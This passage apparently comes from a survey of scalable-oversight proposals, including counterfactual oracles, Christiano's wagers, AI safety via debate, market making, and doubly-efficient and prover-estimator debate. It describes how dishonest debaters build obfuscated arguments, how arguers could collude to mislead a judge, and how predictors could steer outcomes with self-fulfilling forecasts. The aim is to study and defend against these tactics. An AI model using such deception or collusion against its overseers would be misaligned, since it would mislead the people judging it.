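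The data also need preparation. A sentence from the internet becomes a record that a certain source made a certain claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people, whose writing often serves their own goals. The paper states what this preparation must achieve but gives no finished procedure.

Consequence-invariance also has a formal definition, which Bengio and colleagues illustrate with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in this range is correct, so a predictor with a goal could steer the number to 10 by favouring "up" below 10 and "down" above it. The definition rules this out by requiring the predictor to treat positive and negative numbers alike,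 so that a push in one direction at 3 needs an equal push in the opposite direction at −3. It doesn't rule out steering towards 0, which meets this requirement. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that the protection depends on which futures the initial assumptions treat as interchangeable.

### What the safety theorem assumes

A predictor could still be dangerous by accident, and the paper's main theorem bounds how likely this is. A guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates of harm to decide whether to withhold an answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, publishing its answers raises the risk of some specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering.

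The proof sorts predictors into bands by how far they are from the training target. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training multiplies this share in any band. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. In a hypothetical case where *R* is one in a million and *C* is a thousand, that probability is at most one in a thousand.

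The proof takes only a few lines because nearly all of the argument is in its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues assume that some finite *C* exists, and argue informally that both *C* and *R* are small. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences, and *R* to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

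They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't need the errors to be independent. The true figure could be enormously larger, because a network that underestimates the harm of flattery, for example, would make the same mistake with every user. Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would prove little. The problem that Rubi and Johannes described therefore remains largely unsolved. A fixed dataset doesn't determine how a predictor will behave once its answers matter, and the theorem restates that uncertainty in terms of *R* and *C*.

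The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, so it offers no protection from a hazard that the data don't reveal. Many small risks could add up over a series of answers, so the authors assume that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail for the whole series. They leave open what happens when several such predictors interact, the situation that led two counterfactual oracles back to a self-confirming forecast.

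Bengio and colleagues report no system trained this way and leave empirical tests to future work. LawZero says development is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The full design would be expensive to try because it requires training a predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model. It also rules out reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that method rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Dai had identified the two designs as the same, but they led to incompatible training methods.

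### The world in which somebody reads the answer

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, objects to the counterfactual question itself. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), he points out that anyone who reads the answer knows the premise "nobody reads this answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a world different from the one they are in.

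Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Three answers would come true if announced: 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle announced a slightly lower number, the chance of success would fall further, and repeated updates would take it down to 0.1. With no announcement, the chance is 0.4. A counterfactual oracle would therefore answer 0.4, and the chance would then drop to about 0.31 by his formula for the founder's reaction.

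Armstrong and O'Rorke accepted errors of this kind, such as the forecast of 6 for company 20. But 0.4 is a poor basis for the founder's decision whether to go ahead, because that decision depends on what will happen after everybody has read the figure.

Bengio and colleagues had already moved away from the counterfactual answer in their 2026 paper. Their predictor estimates the effect of each possible announcement, and separate software then searches for one that would come true. For company 20, the software would publish 10.5 instead of 6. If several announcements would come true, the software chooses between them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

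Heitzig is less worried about the influence than about this choice, because a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses. Rewarding accuracy doesn't settle the choice either. The average squared error is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so a system that compares only these two has no reason to prefer the founder's success to her failure. With Heitzig's formula, announcing 0 or 1 would make the chance of success 0.05 or 0.95, respectively, and reduce the average squared error to 0.05. No other announcement would have an error that low, but both would be false, and announcing 0 would damage the company.

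His alternative is an oracle that answers with a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of it as their answer. Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster-Tarski theorem on ordered collections guarantees that a smallest set exists, so the oracle has no choice about which set to report. The procedure for finding it starts with the 0.4 that results when the oracle gives no answer, adds the 0.31 that results from announcing 0.4, then adds the reactions to every combination of these two, and continues until nothing new appears.

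For the startup, this produces a range from 0.10 to about 0.26, with some scattered points above it up to 0.4. The result includes the pessimistic answer, 0.1, but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the process starts below 0.8 and drifts downwards. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer from the start, which produces the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. This treats the possible futures evenly but tells the founder very little. The designer has to pick one of the two versions in advance, and so makes some of the choice that Heitzig takes away from the oracle.

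The smallest interval is easier to use when higher forecasts never lead to lower outcomes and a range never provokes a reaction outside those provoked by the single numbers in it. The interval then runs from the outcome without a forecast to the self-confirming value that repeated updating would reach. For company 20, that would be from 6 to 10.5, which gives the reader both the counterfactual forecast and the stable one.

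To calculate any of these sets, the oracle must know how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. Heitzig lists this as an open question, since only the announcement that is made has an observable outcome. Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle needed to learn about only one unusual situation, in which nobody sees the answer, and its operators could create that situation whenever they were willing to go without an answer.

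## How did wagers between arguers become AI debate?

Scoring a counterfactual oracle's answers requires an outcome, such as a company's profit, but many questions never produce one. Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers*, a 2014 post that he republished in 2020, proposes scoring people against a judge's opinion after she has heard the arguments, since she can always supply one.

In his example, Alice and Bob disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces poverty at a reasonable cost, and each hopes to convince Judy. Judy has less time than either of them and lacks the background to follow much of what they say. So she asks them to bet on what she would conclude if she heard their full arguments.

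### Paying Judy to listen

If Alice or Bob refuses an even bet, Judy can treat the matter as settled and save her time. If both accept, she can look for the odds at which they stop accepting.

Suppose both arguers are willing to bet at 2:1, because each thinks they have a two-thirds chance of winning. Judy bets with them separately, and each puts up $200 against her $100. She pays the winner $100 and collects $200 from the loser, so she makes $100. If hearing the argument takes less than $100 worth of her time, she hears it. Her profit is the same whoever wins, so it gives her no reason to favour either side.

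The same calculation works for any odds. Suppose Alice will pay a fraction *a* of a prize for a ticket that wins it if Judy agrees with her, and Bob will pay a fraction *b* for the opposite ticket. After paying the winner, Judy keeps *a* + *b* − 1 times the prize. At 2:1 odds, the prize is $300 and she keeps a third of that, or $100.

Judy can nearly always make a profit when the stakes are very small, because people will pay a few cents for the chance to persuade someone. She therefore raises the stakes until either the profit covers her time or Alice's and Bob's odds meet. If Alice will pay no more than 70% and Bob no more than 30%, Judy learns without listening to either of them that she would probably side with Alice.

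Christiano thought betting on the whole question would save "some time (at best)". He expected more from bets on the claims made along the way. If Alice summarises a study and Bob thinks the summary is misleading, he can offer his own, and they bet on which one Judy would find more helpful in that argument. Judy either relies on the odds or takes the profit and hears that smaller dispute, which can lead to further disputes. She has to read each claim as she would have read it at the start, so Bob can't call an algorithm "efficient" and later win by explaining that the word has a technical meaning.

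In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob argue about the number of trees in North America, which they both know but Judy doesn't. They give separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. If Bob inflates the U.S. figure, Alice bets against it, and they divide the country at the Mississippi. Because Bob's total is too high, at least one of his regional figures must be too high. Alice can keep challenging the inflated figure for smaller and smaller areas until they disagree about the trees on a single hill, which Judy can settle. Bob can foresee this, so he shouldn't want to bet much on the false total.

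Money is awkward to use in a long argument, so Christiano suggested betting attention points, each worth perhaps a minute of Judy's time. An arguer who runs out can make no more claims. To keep luck from deciding the result, he proposed that with *N* similar claims, each bet should be at most 1/√*N* of the total. If Judy sets aside an hour and the argument contains 100 claims, up to 6 minutes can be staked on each. The stakes can then total 600 minutes, ten times the attention she set aside.

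Commenters found weaknesses in the betting. One pointed out that the odds depend on who can afford to take risks, and another that an opponent's willingness to bet at long odds is evidence that you have made a mistake. Christiano replied to the first that it is enough for someone on each side to risk as much as Judy's time is worth, or for Judy to hand out the attention points herself. A third objection was that Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy when a question has many possible answers. Christiano agreed that the scheme needs at least one expert who argues for the truth.

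He had designed it for "delegating decision-making to very intelligent machines", whose time would be less valuable than the overseer's. He wrote that the proposal was simple enough to try, so "eventually we'll hopefully see how it works and why it fails".

### A game with one winner

Four years later Christiano co-wrote *AI safety via debate* with two others, but the paper describes a different origin. Irving and colleagues say they found debate while trying to understand amplification, another of Christiano's ideas. In amplification, a person who can't answer a question divides it into smaller ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the result. Both schemes break a large question into pieces that a person can handle, as the argument about trees does, but amplification relies on a person to think of the right smaller questions, while debate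 relies on an opponent to find the weak point.

The game has five steps:

1. Two players see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A judge reads everything and picks the player who said the most true and useful things.
5. The game is zero-sum.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express passport service takes two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up.

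The players follow a single line of objections and replies instead of listing every consideration for and against both places, and a player who abandons that line loses. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she has admitted that she can't defend Alaska. A debate can therefore be short even when the full case for an answer would be enormous, as long as both players choose their strongest moves. Similarly, a novice can tell which of two Go masters is stronger from the final score of one game.

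The design depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which might be true because a lie has to fit the facts around it. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel. In their example, Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob claims it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that if it were grass, the pixels just above or below would also be green. Bob needs another lie to explain why they aren't, and eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult once the players were skilled.

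### How much could a limited judge check?

Irving and colleagues also made an argument from complexity theory, which classifies questions by the computing resources needed to answer them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. Such a program can answer the questions in the class P without help.

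With one advocate, the judge can also confirm a "yes" to any question in the larger class NP. A standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some combination of yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list. With 100 choices there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but if an advocate supplies one that works, the judge only has to check it against each condition. As far as anyone knows, the advocate has no equally short way to prove that no combination works.

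If two opposing players play perfectly, the judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the prime numbers up to some limit is an example. A program can check every number in turn and store only the count so far, but each extra digit in the limit makes the job about ten times longer.

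Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her to split the count at 500. If she gives the correct 95 for the lower half, she has to claim 74 for the upper half, which contains 73. Bob picks the upper half and she splits it again. After about ten splits, she is defending a single number that she wrongly counted as prime. The judge checks her additions along the way and tests that one number, so Alice's best strategy is to give the right total at the start. A limit of a million takes about 20 splits, so making the task a thousand times larger only doubles the length of the debate.

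Let *H*(*q*, *x*) be 1 if the judge accepts statement *x* as settling question *q*. A single advocate, Alice, can establish that ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1, meaning that the judge accepts some statement. If an opponent, Bob, may reply, the condition becomes ∃*x*∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, meaning that Alice has a statement the judge accepts whatever Bob says. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". By a standard theorem, formulas of this kind with a polynomial number of turns can express every question in PSPACE.

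This result is impressive, but it assumes a judge who never makes mistakes, and people do. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this. They thought that with a good enough judge, only the players' ability would limit debate, but they did not know whether people were good enough. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debate that follows a single line of argument might depend on a premise that both players accept and the judge rejects.

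Long technical arguments raise another doubt. In a dispute over a proof of several thousand pages, the players might narrow their disagreement to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never seen these terms may still manage to check the logic, but Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on that. They also noted that people often draw conclusions from many pieces of weak evidence, and that nobody knows how to break down this kind of reasoning as neatly as a sum.

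The theorem also assumes players with extraordinary computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the honest player may need to simulate an exponential number of steps, and they offer new protocols to avoid this. Researchers made other changes to the rules after encountering obfuscated arguments, in which neither the honest player nor the judge can find the faulty step.

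Training may also fail to find a winning strategy that exists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model players who don't know in advance what convinces the judge and have to learn it from one verdict at a time. In some of their examples, players who cooperate learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, but players who compete never learn them. Wrong verdicts can also multiply a learner's mistakes. For any constant *d* above 1, they construct a problem that a learner can master with *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong *k* times, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels lead to only slightly more than *k* mistakes over a long run.

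Lechner and colleagues also expect AI's main advantage over people to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't, rather than from solving harder computational problems. People can't verify such facts by checking calculations.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The paper's one machine experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two players see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. One player argues for the correct digit, and the other has to argue for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels, up to a total of four or six, and the judge decides which of the two digits fits those pixels better.

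The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The players were not trained. They chose each move with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations and could query the judge during the search. The lying player chose its digit before the first move and kept to it. For each image, the researchers tried all nine possible lies and counted a win for the honest player only if it beat every one.

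| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge alone, random pixels** | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| **Honest player wins, liar may change its digit** | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| **Honest player wins, liar keeps to one digit** | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The judge in the first row works alone and picks from all ten digits, while the judge in the last row compares two at a time, so the tasks differ slightly. In the middle row the judge also picks from all ten, and any wrong choice counts as a win for the liar. Debate still helps there, by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. The much larger gain in the last row shows how important it is to make the liar commit to one answer.

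In most of the successful lies, the dishonest player claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. The honest player couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

The experiment illustrates the game well but avoids its hardest parts. A player can choose misleading pixels but can't lie about what they contain, whereas most statements in a debate about a safety argument could be false. A search program found the moves, so the result doesn't show whether training would make players honest. Researchers have since run debates between language models, with both people and weaker models as judges.

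### What happened to the bets

| | Wagers | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| **What a player risks** | Money or attention points, at odds the player accepts | Winning or losing the game |
| **Disputed sub-claims** | A separate bet on each | One line of argument, followed to a point the judge can check |
| **Saving the judge's time** | The judge hears a dispute only if the odds pay for it | A model trained on the judge's verdicts can score most games |
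| **Who pays for that time** | The arguers | Whoever runs the training |
| **What the overseer gets** | Odds, or a verdict | An answer |

Both designs have one winner and a judge who could never follow the whole argument. Both save effort by predicting the judge's decision. Judy relies on odds set by people who stand to lose money, while Irving and colleagues proposed a reward model like the one that learned to recognise a good backflip. After debate training, the model can answer questions without an opponent or judge.

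Dropping the bets removed an incentive to collude. In the 2:1 example, Alice and Bob together always lose $100 to Judy, so both could gain by settling their disagreement first. Christiano liked this because they might do more research or consult an expert to find out who was right. But if both are willing to mislead Judy, they can also save the $100 by agreeing on a falsehood. Debate is zero-sum, so the players can't both gain by colluding. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both players when both seemed honest, but decided against it because the players could then tell consistent lies together.

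The move to debate also lost useful information, because odds show how confident the arguers are and a plain win or loss doesn't. A player who is behind may even try a wild argument, since losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. To discourage this, Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge could give one player a score between −1 and 1 and the other the opposite score. They also suggested that players state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the player who made it had overstated their confidence. Both changes would restore some of the information that the bets provided.

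### The market returns

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) brings back prices, in the form of a model's predictions. It proposes training two models, a forecaster and an arguer. Given a yes-or-no question, the forecaster predicts how likely a person is to say yes after seeing all the arguments. The arguer then writes the argument that will move this prediction furthest, in either direction. The forecaster predicts again, and the two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops moving. The forecaster's reward depends on how close each prediction was to the person's final view, and the arguer's on how far each argument moved the prediction. After training, the developer keeps the forecaster and discards the arguer.

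The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event that a market's traders are betting on. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the person eventually says yes. A trader with an argument that would raise the chance of a yes to 80% can buy 200 shares for $100, which will then be worth $160 on average, a profit of $60. If the argument raises the chance only to 60%, the profit is $20. Traders therefore use their strongest arguments, and if the price stops moving, nobody has an argument left that would change it. The price is then a forecast of what the person would believe after hearing all the arguments.

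This works only if the arguer is myopic, meaning that it cares only about its current move. Otherwise it could hold back its best argument and swing the forecaster back and forth. Moving a prediction from 50% to 80%, down to 40% and up to 90% covers 120 percentage points, while going straight to 90% covers only 40. Christiano had given up on a similar proposal by Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", because a liar could earn more by releasing information in tiny pieces. Hubinger thought the requirement was acceptable because he expected it to be easier to check whether a model plans beyond one step than whether it plans beyond one debate. The forecaster has to be myopic too, or it might make self-confirming predictions, so Hubinger wanted it to behave like a counterfactual oracle.

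He expected market making to cover every persuasive position, whereas a debate covers only the two that the players choose. But a forecaster that predicts people's final opinions will be wrong about the facts wherever false arguments persuade people better than true ones. Christiano's bets have the same problem, because they pay out based on Judy's opinion rather than the actual number of trees.

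A commenter argued that market making was weaker than debate in terms of complexity theory. A debate judge only has to say which of two arguments is better, while the person in market making has to reach the right conclusion from arguments she can check herself, which limits her to problems in NP. To add 1,000 numbers when each argument may combine only two, a debate needs about ten steps and market making about a thousand.

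Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the forecaster's own predictions for each half of the list, and the person would only have to add the two. This closely resembles Christiano's recursion, in which the odds on a smaller claim help settle a larger one. The commenter accepted that this approach works when every question breaks down into simpler ones, but worried about circular reasoning. The forecaster might support "8 − 5 = 2" by predicting that 2 + 5 is 8, and support that by predicting that 8 − 5 is 2. They agreed that experiments would help.

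*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), a later theoretical paper, starts from a different problem, which is that a persuasive half-truth can earn more than the full story. In its example, a claim raises the evaluator's estimate of an event's probability from 10% to 40%, and missing context would bring it down to 20%. A seller paid according to how valuable the information looks at the time will leave out that context.

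They therefore let copies of a model add information one after another until none of them expects to gain by adding more. The evaluator then uses everything she has heard to work out how much each piece improved her decision. The method applies to any decision, not just yes-or-no ones. In equilibrium, only the first copy speaks, and it chooses the most valuable-looking information that no other copy can profitably follow up. This may not be the best information it has. If a true and useful claim has an easy but misleading rebuttal, and answering the rebuttal takes more effort than the claim is worth, the first copy leaves the claim out.

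### Has anyone tried it with language models?

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024), a course project, used openly available, already trained models for the two roles in market making. It showed that the models could play these roles, but it left out the training and didn't test whether the method works.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure on a larger scale, with 16 models and five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. One copy of a model gave an answer and a probability, and another copy argued for changing it. The exchange ended after ten answers, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers then compared the final answer with the first one.

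The Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on each set of questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the GPT models gained about 3 points and the Llama models about 5, but both gained little or nothing elsewhere. Medium-sized models often gained the most. Qwen 8B improved by at least 11 points on every set. OpenAI's two open-weight models got worse on four of the five sets.

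These gains are hard to attribute to the market. A model that answers again after reading an objection may improve simply because it has considered the question twice, and comparing its new answer with its first can't separate that effect from the market's. The experiment also had no person whose final opinion the forecaster had to predict, no judge weaker than the arguer, and no reward to the arguer for moving the probability. Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies took part in good faith, so they didn't test what happens when the arguer tries to deceive.

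Market making seems to have received little other follow-up. The AI Alignment Forum's page on it is a stub that lists three posts, including Hubinger's original, and no published experiment appears to have trained models on the rewards he proposed.

Language models do trade in more conventional markets. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), three models are each told whether one statement is true and trade shares in an event. A "yes" share pays out if the event's outcome is yes, regardless of what anyone believes. Such a market can reward accuracy directly, but it can't pay out until somebody knows the outcome. Christiano's bets were meant for questions on which the best available answer was Judy's opinion.

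## Why did the rules of debate have to be rewritten?

Irving and colleagues had proved that the honest player wins their game on any question in PSPACE if both players are perfect and the judge never makes a mistake. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested the game on people, with human experts standing in for advanced AI systems, and the dishonest players did far too well. Some of their tricks depended on vague language, and new rules helped against those. Others relied on long arguments containing an error that neither player could find, and much of the later theory of debate is an attempt to deal with them.

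### Arguing about physics

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In each debate, one expert honestly defended the right answer, and another defended a worse one by whatever means worked. A judge without their expertise had up to ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. This is a stricter standard than requiring debate to improve judges' accuracy, but if the game really favours honesty, the advantage should be obvious.

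Unstructured debates worked poorly even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on each. If the honest player asked an awkward question, the dishonest one would claim not to understand it, call it badly defined or ask something else instead, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Speaking first also helped the dishonest player, who could break the problem down in a misleading way and fill in the details with true statements, leaving the honest player no false statement to attack.

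The team therefore gave the debates a fixed structure. Both players state their answers and supporting claims at the same time, then object to each other's claims. The next round covers only one disputed claim. The rounds continue until the dispute is narrow enough to judge, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

This made ambiguity more useful to a liar. Suppose the dishonest player says there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and supports this by claiming three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest player disputes the first claim, the dishonest player can list 2, 3 and 5, and if the second, 5 and 7. Each claim can be defended on its own, but adding them counts 5 twice. This trick is easy to spot, but in the physics debates it relied on phrases such as "the iceberg's displacement", which can be read as including or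 excluding the air inside the ice. Players had about 250 characters to explain the difference to a judge who had never thought about it.

The team responded by adding cross-examination. Whenever a player makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that player. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no record of the debate after that statement, and quote its replies to the judge. In the example, the honest player asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the reply is no, that range contains only one prime and the second claim is false. If the reply is yes, the two ranges overlap, so adding their counts is a mistake. If several copies reply differently, the honest player can show the judge the contradiction.

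The team could not copy human players, so it improvised substitutes. In one version, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answered for the player. In another, a player surprised by a reply could go back and choose a different line of attack. The rule is easy to follow with language models because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, one can remove the later messages from the model's input. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are too long for any judge to read. But it rewards a player for being unpredictable to the opponent's copies while staying consistent with its own copies, and the team suspected that the resulting game had no equilibrium.

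### An error that nobody can find

In one trial, Barnes played both sides. As the dishonest player, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt water farther than another. As the honest player, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

By late 2020 the team believed it could build obfuscated arguments like this for every physics question it had been studying. Formal logic provides a method. To argue that the water level rises when it doesn't, the dishonest player picks a statement *A* that neither player can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. The dishonest player then claims that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true, the water rises. In logic, an "if" statement with a false conclusion is true only when its condition is false, so exactly one of these claims is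 false. The honest player can't say which without settling *A*. The dishonest player can then defend each claim with two more built in the same way. After seven rounds, exactly one of 128 claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

An argument might have 100 steps, all of which have to be right, and contain one error that neither player can locate. If the judge has time to check only five steps, the honest player can do no better than pick five at random, which gives the judge a 5% chance of catching the error. A sound argument always passes. If half of the arguments the judge sees are sound, passing the check raises the chance that an argument is sound from 50% to only 51%. Catching the error 90% of the time would require checking 90 steps, which is most of the work that debate was supposed to save.

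The honest player can tell the judge that an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest player can say the same about a sound argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates the difficulty with a number, the product of two huge primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A liar who says it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. Both players know from the test that one of these claims is false, but they would have to factor the number to say which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

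A judge might learn to distrust that style of argument. The team saw no such warning sign in the physics arguments. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The trials therefore show that skilled people can produce obfuscated arguments, but not how often those arguments would beat a new opponent.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a false one. That holds if the argument is short, or if many steps must be wrong before its conclusion fails. Suppose the conclusion of a 100-step argument fails only when at least 20 steps are wrong. Checking five steps at random would then catch a false argument at least 68% of the time. They thought many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust in this way, partly because experts often know things from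 long experience that they can't break down into steps for a layperson.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the hiding place by making one player write everything down. The basic version works like this:

1. Alice carries out an agreed procedure and records every step in a form that a person could check.
2. Bob examines the record and either accepts the result or names a step that he says is wrong.
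3. A person checks that step alone. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

In the 100-step argument, Bob checks all 100 steps and the judge checks one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest player can win using about as much computation as the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. During training, the players predict what a person would say, and only the final check uses a real person.

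People disagree about matters of judgment, so a second version uses probabilities. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice reviews the literature and estimates, for each study, the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Suppose she says 75% for one study and Bob objects. The operators put the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. An honest player wins at least 60% of these debates, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the right outcome more likely.

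This version must assume that if the probability of each human judgment changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the procedure's final answer changes by at most *K* times that amount. Otherwise Alice could misstate a thousand estimates, each by too little for anyone to notice, and reverse the result.

The number of human judgments depends on *K*, and it can be enormous even when it is constant. When *K* is 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human opinion to settle a single dispute. Researchers seldom try to minimize the constants in proofs like this, and a computer-checked version uses different ones.

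The more serious restriction requires Alice to write out the entire argument, and a person with enough time must be able to check all of it. For a large program, this means documenting why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Debate then loses its original advantage of settling a huge dispute by examining a single line of argument. The restriction also excludes anything a model knows but can't derive in steps that people understand.

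### Asking for odds instead of errors

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, lets the players follow a single line of argument again. It also makes Bob's job easier, because he only has to say how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the error.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
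2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right, and breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, which settles the main claim for scoring purposes. Count the result *z* as 1 for true and 0 for false, and let *p* be Bob's earlier estimate. Alice scores *z* − *p* if she said "too low", *p* − *z* if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right".
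5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a person's judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and later rounds carry more weight.

Suppose Alice defends the faulty 100-step argument and divides it into four blocks of 25 steps. Neither player knows which block contains the error. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and says that exactly one block is wrong, with each equally likely, so each block has a 75% chance of being correct. In any random draw, one block is false and the conclusion fails, just as Bob estimated, so Alice scores nothing. She then picks a block, and for simplicity a person checks it immediately. If she says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 one time in four, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Alice therefore gains nothing on average by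 defending the faulty argument, even though Bob never found the error. An honest answer would have earned her the opening reward.

But Bob could use the same estimates to attack a sound argument. The table shows how much he loses by doing so when every part of the argument is true and Alice knows it.

| Argument | Bob's estimate for the conclusion | His estimate for each part | Alice's average gain |
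|---|---|---|---|
| **False, needs all four blocks** | 0% | 75% | 0 |
| **True, needs all four blocks** | 0% | 75% | 0.25 |
| **True, needs all of 100 steps** | 0% | 99% | 0.01 |
| **True, needs two of three drug trials** | 0% | 33% | 0.67 |

Bob can easily deny a true conclusion that depends on every one of 100 steps, because he can doubt each step so slightly that each of his estimates is nearly right. When two sound trials out of three are enough, he has to claim that two trials always fail, and Alice can easily show that he is wrong about any one of them.

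The protocol's main assumption, stability, limits this fragility. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. For the three true arguments in the table, ρ is 4, 100 and 1.5, and Alice's gain is 1/ρ.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that an honest Alice can get a positive average score against any Bob if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to each part. If she lies, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her gains close to zero, even if her argument is unstable and nobody can find the flaw. When both results apply, Alice answers almost all questions correctly in equilibrium. If she is right but has only fragile arguments, she loses, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims. This is safer than accepting false ones, but it means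 that she cannot win with Barnes and Christiano's long, delicate arguments.

Two details weaken the guarantee in practice. The bound on Bob's extra work grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method for constructing him requires the true answers at every stage. Nobody can run that method, so training would have to find him another way.

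The original main theorem also contained a mistake. It defined stability using the conditional probability of one subclaim given others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and repaired the proof using each subclaim's overall probability. They are now co-authors of the paper, which was revised in July 2026.

### How much further can better rules go?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same stable arguments with a simpler game. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either picks a subclaim to pursue or shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once.

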